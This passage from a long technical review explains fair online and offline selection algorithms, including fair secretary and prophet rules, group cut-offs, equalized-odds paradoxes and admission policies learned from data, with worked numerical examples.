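If the groups are equally likely to contain the best candidate, both times are one half. The best member of a group, arriving at time t, gets the job only if neither group has produced an acceptable candidate since the halfway point. For large groups, this has probability (0.5/t)². Summing over t gives each group's best member a 25 percent chance, so the employer has a 50 percent chance of hiring the best member of a group. This is higher than the 37 percent in the ordinary secretary problem because hiring either group's best member counts. Half of those hires are the best overall,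 so the employer hires the best candidate overall 25 percent of the time.

The benchmark is an employer who sees every candidate before choosing but cannot compare candidates across groups. This employer can only pick the best member of one group, which succeeds half the time when there are two equally likely groups. The online method's competitive ratio, which is its success rate divided by the benchmark's, is then one half. With k equally likely groups, the ratio is k^(−1/(k−1)), which is 0.58 for three groups and 0.77 for ten. The ratio rises even though the online employer succeeds less often. With ten groups, the online employer succeeds only 7.7 percent of the time and the benchmark 10 percent.

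This method's fairness comes from the aim of finding the best candidate, since Correa and colleagues did not impose any fairness condition. The employer with full information always picks from the group with the highest pⱼ, however small its lead. An online employer who considered only that group would miss good candidates from the others, so the optimal method considers everyone and treats groups with equal pⱼ equally.

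It is easy to overstate how evenly the method treats unequal groups. Correa and colleagues give an example in which the best candidate is a woman with probability 60 percent and a man with probability 40 percent, and conclude that the method picks a woman "at most 33% more often than a man". Their theorem limits the difference between the two probabilities, so the 33 refers to percentage points. The formulas give a waiting time of 0.43 for women and 0.60 for men. With large groups, the employer then hires a woman 51 percent of the time, a man 23 percent of the time and nobody 26 percent of the time. Women get the job more than twice as often as men, although the best candidate was only one and a half times as likely to be a woman. Someone also has to choose the prior, and a biased prior would lead directly to biased hiring.

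Correa and colleagues compared their method with two others. One applied the ordinary secretary rule to all candidates' scores, ignoring groups. The other drew a group by lottery and applied the rule to that group alone. The first experiment used four groups, with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 candidates and equal pⱼ. Over 20,000 runs, the method that ignored groups selected almost entirely from the largest one. The other two selected about equally from all four, but the new method found the best member of the chosen group 1.72 times as often as the lottery method did, close to the theoretical prediction of 1.71 for four large groups.

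The pattern was the same on real data. In one test, the task was to choose a bank customer to ask for feedback, with the length of past phone calls as the score and five age bands as the groups. The rule that ignored groups made about 80 percent of its picks from a single age band. The new method picked evenly across the bands and found the best customer in a band 1.76 times as often as the lottery did. A test on users of the social network Pokec, grouped by body mass index and scored by number of followers, also gave a ratio of 1.76.

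### Giving each group a fixed chance

Correa and colleagues also study a fair version of the prophet problem. The employer can now compare all the candidates but suspects that the values are biased, so it fixes in advance the probability that the person hired comes from each group. The benchmark is the best rule that sees all the values and meets the same requirement.

Let qᵢ be the probability that this benchmark picks candidate i. The online employer adjusts the threshold for each arrival so that it hires candidate i with probability qᵢ/2. This is possible because the halved probabilities add up to at most one half, so the post is still open at least half the time when any candidate arrives. Halving every group's chance keeps the groups in the right proportion. The employer's value is at least half of the benchmark's, and no fair online rule can guarantee more. If all the values come from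 the same distribution and the groups' chances match their sizes, the employer can use a factor of 2/3 instead of 1/2.

These rules achieve fairness partly by leaving the post empty, which can lower the average value of the outcome. In one experiment, Correa and colleagues treated each of 1,000 candidates as a separate group and drew their values from a distribution with a mean of 500. The two fair rules averaged 298 and 389, counting an empty post as zero. An employer who hired the candidate at a randomly chosen position in the queue would also have given everyone the same chance, and would have averaged 500. The average of 389 still satisfies the theoretical guarantee, because the best of 1,000 such draws averages about 551, and two-thirds of that is 367.

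In another experiment by Correa and colleagues, with 50 values drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the better fair rule averaged 0.66. That is 69 percent of the optimal unfair rule's average, which is 0.96 when calculated by working backwards from the last candidate. The paper reports 88 percent because it gives the optimal rule an average of 0.75, which is too low.

### The same chance whoever you are and whenever you come

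Arsenis and Kleinberg ask for fairness to individuals. The usual optimal rule lowers its standard as fewer candidates remain, so a mediocre candidate has no chance early on but may succeed late. A strong candidate is better off arriving early, before the position is filled. With a constant standard, arriving late no longer helps a mediocre candidate, but arriving early still helps a strong one.

They define two conditions. Under *identity-independent fairness*, everyone with the same value x has the same probability p(x) of being hired. Under *time-independent fairness*, each person's probability of being hired, given their value, is the same whatever the order of arrival. Both probabilities are averages over the other candidates' possible values. Neither condition limits how differently the employer may treat two people with close but unequal values, a question other work on online selection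 addresses.

Identity can matter even when the decision maker sees everyone at once. In one of their examples, a ride-sharing platform has one driver and two customers. Odysseus asks for a ride every day and Penelope asks once every m days. If m is 9, the seemingly fair rule of tossing a coin whenever both ask makes Penelope lose half of her requests and Odysseus only one in 18. If the platform instead gives Penelope the ride nine times out of ten when both ask, each loses a tenth of their requests.

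The online version works similarly. Suppose Ines suits a job with probability 1/2 and Omar with probability 2/3, and a suitable hire is worth 1. An ordinary employer hires the first suitable person. If Ines comes first, she always gets the job when she is suitable, but a suitable Omar gets it only half the time. If Omar comes first, a suitable Ines gets it a third of the time.

The employer can satisfy both conditions by giving Omar and Ines each a 60 percent chance of being hired when suitable, whichever of them comes first. If Omar comes first and is suitable, the employer hires him with probability 0.6. The post is then still open 60 percent of the time when Ines arrives, so the employer must hire her whenever it is open and she is suitable. If Ines comes first and is suitable, the employer hires her with probability 0.6. The post then stays open 70 percent of the time, and if it is open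 and Omar is suitable, the employer hires him with probability 6/7. No higher equal chance is possible, because when Omar came first the post would be filled too often before Ines arrived. The expected value falls from 0.83 to 0.70, and the risk of hiring nobody rises from 17 to 30 percent.

Arsenis and Kleinberg prove that an employer can always satisfy both conditions and still get half of what an unconstrained prophet gets. They start from a relaxed problem in which the employer sees everything and the limit of one hire only has to hold on average. This problem always has a best solution that gives equal chances to people with equal values. The employer halves these chances, so it makes at most half a hire on average. The post is therefore still open at least half the time when each candidate arrives, and the employer can flip a weighted coin to give that candidate exactly the halved chance.

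An ordinary online employer also cannot guarantee more than half of the prophet's value, so fairness does not lower the worst-case guarantee. It can still reduce what the employer gets in particular cases. Suppose the first candidate is certainly worth 1 and the second is worth 1 with a probability of 1 percent. An ordinary employer hires the first and gets 1. Under identity-independent fairness, the two candidates must have the same chance of being hired if both are worth 1. Those chances cannot add up to more than 1, so neither can exceed one half, and the employer gets about 0.5.

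The employer does not need to know the distributions exactly. With two past observations from each candidate's distribution, it can satisfy both conditions and guarantee a ninth of the prophet's value. It uses the highest of the first observations as its standard. It hires a candidate who beats the standard only if no earlier candidate did and none of the second observations for this candidate and the later ones would have. The second observations stand in for people who have not arrived, so an early candidate must pass as many checks as a late one.

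### The guarantee collapses if someone must be hired

All these rules sometimes leave the post empty. In the ordinary prophet problem, an employer loses nothing by promising always to hire, because it can take the last candidate if it has rejected everyone else. Arsenis and Kleinberg show that adding this promise to either fairness condition removes the guarantee.

An employer who reaches the last candidate with the post still open has to hire that person, however weak. So the last candidate's chance of being hired cannot depend on their value. Under identity-independent fairness, the same must hold for everyone else, and the only possible rule gives each of n candidates a chance of 1/n. Time-independent fairness leads to a similar result, because any candidate could come last.

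Suppose 200 candidates are each worth 100 with a probability of 1 percent and are otherwise worth nothing. A prophet expects 86.6. An employer who must hire someone and be fair in either sense expects 1, the value of an average candidate. Changing the numbers can make this gap arbitrarily wide. It is not yet known whether an employer who sees everyone first could avoid this result. When candidates arrive one at a time, the practical choice is between letting some searches end without a hire and letting timing or identity affect people's chances.

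### Fairness to the best candidate when a model predicts scores

Many employers have a model's predictions about candidates before they meet them. In *Fair Secretaries with Unfair Predictions*, Balkanski, Ma and Maggiori (2024) study a secretary problem in which the employer starts with a predicted value for each candidate and learns the true value on arrival. An earlier algorithm by Fujii and Yoshida hires someone close to the best when the predictions are accurate, and guarantees a fixed fraction of the best candidate's value when they are not. Balkanski and colleagues show that if the model underrates the best candidate, that candidate may have no chance of being hired by this algorithm.

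Their own algorithm always hires someone whose value falls short of the best by at most four times the largest prediction error. It also gives the best candidate at least a 1 in 16 chance of being hired, however wrong the predictions are. It does this by not hiring the predicted favorite too soon. If the favorite arrives early or proves disappointing, the employer checks whether any later candidates have nearly as high a prediction, allowing for the errors seen so far. If there are any, the employer lets the favorite go and is prepared to take the last of them, which leaves time for someone better to appear.

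The guaranteed one in 16 chance is much lower than the 37 percent chance that the best candidate has if the employer ignores the predictions. Other researchers have shown that some loss is unavoidable, since an algorithm that makes full use of perfect predictions cannot guarantee the best candidate more than about a one in three chance. In simulations with 100 candidates, the new algorithm did far better than its guarantee. When every candidate had the same prediction and the true values were close together, it selected the best candidate about 37 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent for Fujii and Yoshida's algorithm.

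### When the order may be the worst possible

A warm-up is useful only if early candidates resemble later ones, which random order ensures. If the best people tend to apply early, or if one group hears about a vacancy late, the warm-up can mislead the employer. Several newer papers therefore allow for the worst possible order.

Zargari, Nekouyan and colleagues (2025), in *Online Multi-Class Selection with Group Fairness Guarantee*, reserve a fixed number of places for each group. The employer does not know how many people will come from each group, so it cannot risk waiting. In their simplest method, the employer accepts the first members of each group, whatever their value, until that group's reserve is full. It then fills the other places with people whose value exceeds a threshold that rises as places run out. Someone who belongs to several groups counts towards each group's reserve. As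 long as enough members of each group arrive, the reserves are filled ex post, meaning in every actual outcome and not only on average.

The benchmark for this method is the best set chosen without the reserves, so the method's ratio reflects both the value lost by not knowing the future and the value lost to the reserves. Suppose two of four places are reserved for group B, every B is worth 1 and every A is worth 10. The benchmark set is four As, worth 40. Even an employer who knew the future could get only 22 while honoring the reserves, so 55 percent is the highest possible ratio in this case.

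In *Diversity-Fair Online Selection*, Hu, Li and Wu (2025) study an employer who wants to maximize the lowest expected utility among d overlapping groups, instead of meeting fixed floors. They compare the result with the best that could be achieved with full knowledge of the arrivals. If the employer has no exact information about group totals, no method can guarantee more than a share of the order of 1/d of that benchmark. If the employer knows how many members of each group will come, it can guarantee a share of 1/(13.7√d), and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

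Knowing the totals helps in theory, but the guarantee that uses them is better than the simple guarantee of 1/d only when there are at least 187 groups. With four groups, it is 3.7 percent, compared with 25 percent for the simple guarantee. Both guarantees concern expected utility, so a group may still get nobody in a particular round.

The people choosing may also need fair treatment. *Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin, 2025) describes a mathematics department whose hiring board is half theoreticians and half applied mathematicians. The two candidates with the highest total score both suit the applied mathematicians but have no value to the theoreticians. A fair rule should give each half of the board someone it values, even though the board decides on each candidate immediately.

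A standard condition in voting theory requires that if a group of voters is large enough to deserve some of the places and agrees on candidates to fill them, at least one member of the group ends up as satisfied as those candidates would have made them. When voters can only approve or disapprove, online rules come reasonably close to meeting this condition. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin prove that when voters give scores, no online rule can meet any fixed fraction of it with certainty.

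Suppose ten voters are filling ten places. Each of the first ten candidates is worth slightly less than 1 to a different voter and nothing to the others. Each voter is a tenth of the electorate and so deserves one of the ten places. A better candidate for that voter may never arrive, so the rule has to accept each of the ten in turn. Ten more candidates then arrive, each worth 10 to every voter. Choosing these ten would have given every voter a satisfaction of 100, but the places are already filled and each voter has less than 1. Raising the later candidates' scores makes the shortfall arbitrarily large. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin therefore turn to rules that involve some risk. In the department's case, their three rules each choose one theoretician and one applied mathematician, though not the same pair.

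### One half of what?

Three of the guarantees above are equal to one half, but each measures the employer against a different benchmark.

| Method | What the employer relies on | Guarantee | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoyanovich and colleagues | Random order, group sizes | 1/e of the value of the reserved places | The best set under the same bounds |
| Correa and colleagues, two equally likely groups | Random order | 1/2 of the success rate | A full-information employer who cannot compare groups and has no duty to be fair |
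| Correa and colleagues, fixed group chances | Known distributions | 1/2 of the value | The best full-information rule with the same group chances |
| Arsenis and Kleinberg | Known distributions | 1/2 of the value | A prophet with no duty to be fair |
| Zargari and colleagues | A known range of values | A share that depends on the range and the reserves | The best set that ignores the reserves |
| Hu and colleagues | Exact group totals | A share of the order of 1/√d | The best full-information choice for the same fairness aim |

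The difference can be large. Suppose a candidate from group A is certainly worth 100 and one from group B is certainly worth 1. If both groups must have the same chance of selection, the best fair rule averages 50.5, even with perfect foresight, and half of that is about 25. Arsenis and Kleinberg's guarantee is half of 100, or 50, because their conditions let the employer favor the more valuable candidate.

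## What changes when the rule must be fixed before the pool is known?

Many universities publish their admission criteria before anyone applies, and an employer can set a pass mark before opening the first application. When the rule is published in advance, applicants know what they have to achieve, but they can also tailor their applications to it. Fixing the rule early also makes favoritism harder, because nobody can shape it around a particular applicant.

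Zhu, Wu and Zheng (2026), in *Selection of the Best Policy under Fairness Constraints for Subpopulations*, give practical reasons for applying one policy to everyone. Running a separate policy for each group multiplies the cost, the decision maker may not know which group a person belongs to, and a uniform policy is easier to explain, audit and defend. Their method tests several policies on samples from each group and looks for the one with the highest average performance among those that reach a minimum in every group. If the minimum is 0, a policy with an expected result of 1 in both groups beats one with 4 in one group and −1 in the other, even though the second policy has the higher average. In data from the International Stroke Trial, setting a minimum for elderly patients changed which treatment came out best.

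Such a minimum applies only to the expected result in each group, just as a selection rule fixed in advance sets people's chances of being selected but not how many are selected.

### A cut-off for each group

Suppose an employer wants a rule that selects 10 percent of applicants on average, with equal selection rates in two groups. The rule must then select 10 percent of each group, so the employer can solve the problem one group at a time. Within a group, the best rule takes the highest scorers, by the same exchange argument that justifies the greedy method. The employer therefore sets each group's cut-off at the score that 10 percent of the group exceed. If several people score exactly at the cut-off, a lottery among them can bring the selection rate to 10 percent.

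Equal opportunity also leads to separate cut-offs. Suppose the employer wants as many successful hires as possible, and let r be the share of capable applicants that it selects from each group. The number of successes is then r times the number of capable applicants, so the best rule achieves the highest r with the places available. The employer uses the fewest places to reach a given r in a group if it starts with the people most likely to succeed. The result is Cole's rule of 1973. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro derived group-specific cut-offs in 2016, as did Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues in 2017.

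To see what the cut-offs do, suppose groups A and B are equally large and their scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 0 in group A and −0.5 in group B. For equal opportunity, suppose also that the scores are accurate and anyone above 0 is qualified, so 50 percent of group A and 31 percent of group B are qualified.

| Rule | Cut-off for A | Cut-off for B | Share of A selected | Share of B selected | Mean selected score |
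|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 1.07 | 1.07 | 14.2% | 5.8% | 1.56 |
| Equal opportunity | 1.16 | 0.93 | 12.4% | 7.6% | 1.55 |
| Four-fifths rule | 1.22 | 0.85 | 11.1% | 8.9% | 1.53 |
| Equal selection rates | 1.28 | 0.78 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.51 |

Moving from one cut-off to equal rates lowers the mean selected score by about 0.05. About 21 percent of the places go to Bs who scored between 0.78 and 1.07 instead of As who scored between 1.07 and 1.28. These Bs score 0.26 lower on average than the As they replace, and everyone else keeps their place. Choosing at random would give a mean of −0.25, so moving to equal rates loses about 3 percent of what the employer gains by using scores.

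The effect of equal opportunity depends on who counts as qualified. If the qualifying score were 1 instead of 0, the cut-offs would be 1.08 and 1.06, and they would select almost the same candidates as a single cut-off.

### Equal chances, unequal results

With cut-offs of 1.28 and 0.78, every applicant has a 10 percent chance of selection before we know their score. If 100 people from each group apply, the number selected from each group follows a binomial distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 3.

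The result passes the four-fifths rule when the smaller count is at least 80 percent of the larger. For example, ten and eight pass, but ten and seven fail. The pairs that pass have a total probability of 41.2 percent, so a selection rule with equal chances fails the test 58.8 percent of the time. The two counts are equal only 9.4 percent of the time.

Chance alone causes these failures, and they become rarer as the pool grows. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the rule fails about 10 percent of the time, and with 10,000 it almost never fails.

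The total number selected is also uncertain. The employer expects to select 20 of the 200 applicants, but it selects more than 20 about 44 percent of the time. If it has only 20 places, it needs a second rule for those years, such as a waiting list or a lottery, and that rule also affects the selection rates.

An employer that instead promises to take the ten highest scorers from each group avoids both problems but can't tell applicants what score they will need. So an employer with a small pool has to choose between promising a score and promising a head count.

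### Adjusting to the pool's composition

A rule can also depend on how many people apply from each group, with everything else fixed. *Optimal data-driven hiring with equity for underrepresented groups* (Zhu and Ryzhov, 2022) studies an employer with one vacancy and requires the chance of hiring from group B to equal B's share of the applicants. If four of ten applicants are from group B, that chance must be 40 percent, even if B's share is usually different.

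This condition falls between ex ante and ex interim fairness because it treats the group membership of this year's applicants as known but averages over their qualifications. With only one vacancy, the outcome itself cannot be balanced across groups.

Let R_A and R_B be the predicted performance of the best applicant in each group, K the number of applicants, and K_B the number from group B. The optimal rule is to hire the best B if

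R_B − R_A ≥ q, where Pr(R_B − R_A ≥ q) = K_B/K,

and otherwise to hire the best A. The reasoning is short. Any fair rule must hire from group B with probability K_B/K. Hiring the best B instead of the best A changes the employer's result by R_B − R_A, so the employer should use up that probability on the occasions when the difference is largest.

In the example with normal scores, q is exactly −0.5. If we add half a point to the score of every applicant from group B, all ten applicants' scores have the same distribution, and the highest scorer comes from group B with probability 4/10. The employer can therefore add the half point and hire the highest scorer. The cut-offs of 1.28 and 0.78 differ by the same half point.

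When the groups also differ in spread, ranking applicants by their percentile within their own group is still fair, but Zhu and Ryzhov show that another fair rule can yield higher average performance. Suppose one person applies from each group, and fairness requires that each have a 50 percent chance of being hired. Performance is evenly spread between 0.375 and 0.625 in group A and between 0 and 1 in group B. Hiring the applicant with the higher percentile gives an average performance of 0.604. The optimal q is 0, so the best fair rule hires the better performer, which raises the average to 0.628. The percentile rule does worse because it would hire an applicant from A at the 70th percentile, who performs at 0.55, over one from B at the 60th, who performs at 0.60.

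Zhu and Ryzhov reject the rule of always hiring the candidate with the best predicted performance, because competition magnifies small differences between groups. They prove that if two groups have the same average but one has even slightly less spread, the chance that someone from the less spread-out group gets the job can shrink towards zero as the pool grows. A difference in averages has a similar effect. In the example with normal scores, a single cut-off gives group B 29 percent of the places when the employer selects one applicant in ten, but only 15 percent when it selects one in 1,000.

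To use the optimal rule, an employer must know how performance is distributed in each group, which in practice it estimates from past records. Zhu and Ryzhov prove that no rule estimated from a finite set of records can guarantee exact fairness unless it ignores qualifications. The estimated rule determines which combinations of applicants lead to a hire from group B, but the probability of those combinations depends on the true distributions, which may differ from the estimates. Only a rule that ignores qualifications, such as always hiring the first name on the list, gives the right chances under every possible distribution.

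When Zhu and Ryzhov's rule is estimated from n past records, the probability that it makes a different choice from the ideal rule falls in proportion to 1/√n, so halving that probability takes about four times as many records. Zhu and Ryzhov prove that no method can improve on this rate in general.

In a simulation with 1,000 past records and ten applicants for each job, 15 percent of the population belonged to a minority whose scores were less spread out. Always hiring the best predicted performer gave the minority 9.9 percent of the jobs. The fair rule gave them 15 percent and achieved 99.8 percent of the performance.

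### A search plan that is fair on average

The employer studied by Aminian and colleagues pays for each interview, so it has to plan whom to interview as well as whom to hire. It can work out the whole plan before the first interview, including what to do after each possible result.

Without a fairness condition, the best plan gives every candidate an index σ, defined by

E[max(v − σ, 0)] = c,

where v is the candidate's unknown value and c is the cost of the interview. If the employer already had someone worth exactly σ, interviewing this candidate would just pay for itself. The employer interviews people in order of their index and stops when the best person seen so far is worth more than the next index.

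Aminian and colleagues illustrate this with four candidates for one job. Each interview costs 1, and each candidate is equally likely to have the higher or the lower value.

| Candidate | Group | Higher value | Lower value | Index | Index after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | A | 9 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | B | 8 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | B | 7 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The ordinary plan interviews candidates 1, 2, 3 and 4 in that order and stops as soon as one turns out to have the higher of their two possible values. Its expected value is 7.06 after interview costs, but a candidate from group B gets the job less than 19 percent of the time.

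Suppose the employer wants each group to get the job half the time. A simple solution is to toss a coin to choose a group and search only that one. But this reduces the expected value to 5.75, because the employer can't turn to the other group when the first two interviews go badly.

The optimal plan treats everyone in group B as worth 1 more and everyone in group A as worth 1 less. This leaves the order within each group unchanged, but candidates 1 and 3 are now tied, as are candidates 2 and 4. If the employer breaks every tie in favor of group A, it interviews in the order 1, 3, 2, 4 and hires from group A 69 percent of the time. If it breaks ties in favor of group B, it interviews in the order 3, 1, 4, 2 and hires from group B 69 percent of the time. Choosing between the two orders by coin toss gives each group a 50 percent chance of the hire, with an expected value of 6.56. The fairness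 condition therefore lowers the original value by 7 percent, compared with 19 percent when the employer searches only one group.

Both the adjustment and the coin are necessary. A smaller adjustment would leave group A ahead however the employer broke ties, and a larger one would put group B ahead. In general, Aminian and colleagues find the adjustment by solving a one-variable convex problem, then mix two ways of breaking ties in the proportion that makes the condition hold exactly. With several conditions, such as one on interviews and another on hires, mixing only the extreme ways of breaking ties may not be enough, so they give a more elaborate method that still runs in polynomial time.

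When a condition applies to interviews rather than hires, the employer adjusts the cost of interviewing instead of the candidate's value, which can change the order within a group. The condition can also encourage token interviews. If a group contains strong candidates who are expensive to interview and weak ones who are cheap, the employer can meet its target by interviewing only the weak ones. Aminian and colleagues suggest counting an interview toward the target only if the candidate's value turns out to be above a chosen level.

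All these conditions hold only on average. After the coin toss, one group has a 69 percent chance of the job and the other 31 percent. Hiring nobody would also satisfy equal expected hires. In simulations with heavily biased scores, the optimal plan sometimes left places empty to keep the groups equal. Aminian and colleagues leave open how to balance the interviews in a single search for a top executive.

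### Equalized odds with limited places

A published rule will apply to many pools, so we can also ask whether its decisions change sensibly from one pool to another. Gölz, Kahng and Procaccia asked this about equalized odds in *Paradoxes in Fair Machine Learning*. Equalized odds combines equal opportunity with a matching requirement for applicants who would fail.

In the pool of 800 applicants, 160 As and 40 Bs have high scores, and there are only 200 places. Cole's rule selects 39 percent of the capable applicants in each group, but it also selects 10.3 percent of the Bs who would fail, compared with 7.4 percent of the As who would fail.

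Gölz and colleagues picture each possible selection from a group as a point (x, y), where x is the share of capable applicants selected and y is the share of the others selected. Taking the highest scorers first keeps y as low as possible for every x and traces a curve. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which can't lie below either curve. The point must also use up the places. In this pool, 420 people would succeed and 380 would fail, so

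420x + 380y = 200.

The best point that meets these conditions is x = 0.386 and y = 0.1. It lies on group B's curve, so the employer takes the highest scorers from group B, all 40 in the top band and 48 from the middle. But it lies above group A's curve, because the test predicts success more accurately in group A. To raise group A's error rate to the same level, the employer has to deliberately select some weaker candidates from that group. For example, it could take 100 high scorers and 12 middle scorers from group A and reject 60 other high scorers. The total number of successes is 162, compared with 165 under Cole's rule and 180 with no fairness condition.

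Equalized odds, unlike equal opportunity, may rule out a simple cut-off even within a group. According to Gölz and colleagues, Corbett-Davies and colleagues had already shown that equalized odds conflicts with holding everyone to the same standard.

Gölz and colleagues then test the condition against three requirements from the theory of fair division, which studies how to share out limited goods:

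- *Resource monotonicity:* if there are more places, nobody's chance should fall.
- *Population monotonicity:* if someone withdraws and the number of places stays the same, nobody else's chance should fall.
- *Consistency:* if someone leaves and takes their share of the places with them, everyone else's chance should stay the same.

Selecting the people most likely to succeed, with no fairness condition, meets all three. Under equalized odds, an employer can satisfy resource monotonicity without losing any successes if it chooses carefully which members of each group to select.

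Population monotonicity is much harder to satisfy. Suppose the 40 high-scoring Bs withdraw from the pool of 800, leaving 760 people for the same 200 places. Everyone who withdrew had been certain of a place, yet under the best rule that satisfies equalized odds, the high-scoring As' chance of a place falls from at least 62.5 percent to at most 61.4 percent. The test now predicts success less accurately in group B, so the employer will select more Bs who fail, and it has to match that error rate in group A by turning away more strong As. Gölz and colleagues prove that no rule can avoid this paradox in every pool and still guarantee any fixed fraction of the successes that the best rule under equalized odds would achieve.

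Consistency is even harder to satisfy. Suppose everyone leaves except the As in one score band and the Bs in another. Within a band, the employer can't distinguish those who would succeed from those who would fail, so both have the same chance of being selected. Equalized odds requires this chance to be equal across the two bands, and consistency requires it to be the same as in the full pool. Since this applies to any such pair of bands, everyone in the full pool must have the same chance. In the pool of 800, that means a lottery with an expected 105 successes.

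Students sometimes withdraw, and budgets sometimes grow, after a university makes its first offers. Equalized odds may then require the university to reduce one student's award only because another student left. Keeping the original awards avoids this injustice, but they may no longer satisfy equalized odds among the remaining students.

### Admission rules revised every year

Another possibility is to fix the rule within each year but improve it between years. Yiepnou and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Sequential Cohort Selection under Uncertainty*, develop this approach in a revised version of the university admissions study by Nana and Dimitrakakis. The value of a class depends on its members together:

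u = Σₖ log(Σᵢ aᵢyᵢₖ) − c × (number admitted),

where aᵢ is 1 if the university admits applicant i and 0 otherwise, yᵢₖ is the applicant's grade in course k, and c is the cost of each admission.

The logarithm gives each additional strong student in a course less value than the one before. A student with a grade of 4 adds 0.41 to the utility of a class whose grades in that course total 8, but only 0.10 when they total 40. The logarithm therefore favors a class with strengths in every course, and it also limits the size of the class. With three courses and equally good students, utility is highest at 3/c members, which is 30 when c is 0.1 and 3,000 when c is 0.001.

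Because the value of a student depends on who else gets in, the university can't find the best rule by scoring applicants separately. Yiepnou and Dimitrakakis use a *policy gradient*, which improves the rule by trial and error on simulated pools:

1. Draw a pool of applicants from a statistical model of who applies.
2. Use the current rule's admission probabilities to draw several possible classes from that pool.
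3. Predict the grades of each class and calculate its utility.
4. Adjust the rule to make the classes with high utility more likely, and repeat.

They try two kinds of rule. A logistic formula adds up weighted items from the applicant's record and converts the total into a probability. A small neural network can also use combinations of items. After each year, the university updates its model of who applies, using everyone's applications, and its model of grades, using only the students it admitted. It then calculates a new rule for the following year.

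The network did better when admission was costly. With c at 0.1, its admission rate fell below 20 percent in later years while its utility rose, but the logistic formula's utility often stayed near or below zero. With c at 0.08, rules that the university updated every year overtook those it had trained only once, and a fixed cut-off on predicted grades did far worse than either. The cut-off may have done badly partly because of where it was set, since it doesn't adjust to the cost of a place as the trained rules do. Updating the network only every two or three years did little harm, but longer gaps made its results unstable.

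When the penalty for admitting students was low, the differences were small, and training may have stopped too early. With c at 0.001, an average student is worth admitting until the class reaches about 3,000. The simulated dataset had 1,000 applicants, so the best rule would have admitted nearly all of them, but the yearly rules admitted only 50 to 55 percent.

Yiepnou and Dimitrakakis measure fairness between men and women but do not enforce it. They add the overall gap in selection rates to the gap in selection rates among applicants whose expected marginal contribution to the class exceeds the cost of admission. The total stayed low and fell almost to zero for the network in later years. But this test used the low admission cost, at which about half the applicants got in. Differences between groups matter more when a university is highly selective, so the result is weak evidence about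 selective universities. In a separate test, the gaps also shrank as the number of applicants grew. Yiepnou and Dimitrakakis credit the network's flexibility for its faster improvement, but chance differences between groups would also shrink in larger pools.

All these results come from a simulator. Its applicants imitate records from a Norwegian admissions database, but the simulator generates their university grades with a linear model. The university in the experiment also learns with a linear model, so it starts with the right kind of formula. Every year's applicants come from the same generator, so the experiments show that a university can learn about a stable population, but they are a poor test of whether it can keep up with a changing one.

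Greater flexibility also weakens one reason for fixing a rule in advance, which is that applicants can judge their chances. An applicant can check their grades against a cut-off, but few could work out their chances from the weights of a neural network. And if the university revises the rule every year, a pupil choosing courses three years before applying doesn't know which rule they will face.

### Missing outcomes for rejected applicants

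Because no one learns how rejected applicants would have done, the selection rule both reduces the data and determines which outcomes are missing, which makes some mistakes permanent.

Suppose the employer in the pool of 800 wrongly believes that middle-scoring Bs succeed 40 percent of the time, when the true figure is 60 percent. It fills its 200 places with high scorers, so it never hires a middle-scoring B and never finds out that it was wrong. If it had instead believed that they succeed 95 percent of the time, it would have hired them and soon corrected the error. Undue pessimism about a group can therefore last much longer than undue optimism.

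One remedy is to give people below the cut-off a small chance of being hired. If the employer hires each middle-scoring B with probability 0.05, then each year it takes on about four of the 80 in place of high scorers and loses an average of 1.2 successes. After five years it has seen about 20 outcomes, and the standard error of its estimate is about 11 percentage points, so even a 20-point mistake may not be obvious. An employer that knows every applicant's chance of being hired can also correct its records by giving more weight to the outcomes of people who were unlikely to be hired. A strict cut-off makes this correction impossible because everyone below it has no chance of being hired.

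Yiepnou and Dimitrakakis get some of this exploration from Thompson sampling. Each year, the university randomly draws one model of grades from those its data make plausible, and designs its rule as if that model were true. If it knows little about a type of applicant, the model it draws will sometimes predict high grades for them, and the university will then admit more of these applicants and learn how they do. As it learns more, the draws become more alike and it experiments less. Yiepnou and Dimitrakakis acknowledge that this does not recover the missing outcomes of rejected applicants.

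It also does not solve the problem of unrecorded information. If interviewers admitted a few low scorers because they seemed unusually determined, those students may do well, and the data will then make low scorers in general look more promising than they are. Yiepnou and Dimitrakakis suggest that future work apply methods from causal inference to such cases.

An employer can equalize selection rates despite these gaps in the data, because it can set the cut-offs from the scores of everyone who applied. Errors in predicting performance would lower the quality of its hires but leave the expected rates equal. The employer cannot ensure equal opportunity or equalized odds in the same way. Even Zhu and Ryzhov's guarantee on how fast their rule approaches the ideal assumes a random sample of past applicants whose performance is known, while an ordinary employer knows the performance only of the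 people it hired.

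## Can a selection be fair to each individual?

In the pool of ten, an employer who takes the top four gives the last place to an A who scored 84 and rejects another A who scored 80. A second test could easily have put them in the other order. Choosing a different four does not help, because every possible set leaves out someone who scored within six points of someone it includes. Only a lottery lets the employer give similar chances to people with similar scores.

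In 2012, Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and three colleagues made this idea into a definition of individual fairness. If pᵤ and pᵥ are the chances of selection for candidates u and v, a procedure is individually fair if

|pᵤ − pᵥ| ≤ D(u, v) for every pair of candidates.

D(u, v) measures how different the two candidates are for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two candidates at distance 0 must have the same chance of being selected, while at distance 1 their chances may differ by any amount. The definition does not specify who should choose the distances, although they determine how much the chances may differ. The table shows the best lottery for the pool of ten when each point of score may change a candidate's chance by at most a given amount.

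| Most that one point may change a chance | Chance for 95 | Chance for 84 | Chance for 80 | Chance for 60 | Average total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal chances) | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 312.8 |
| 2 percentage points | 74% | 52% | 44% | 4% | 336.1 |
| 10 percentage points | 100% | 67% | 27% | 0% | 355.5 |
| No limit (top four) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 357 |

### Filling a fixed number of places

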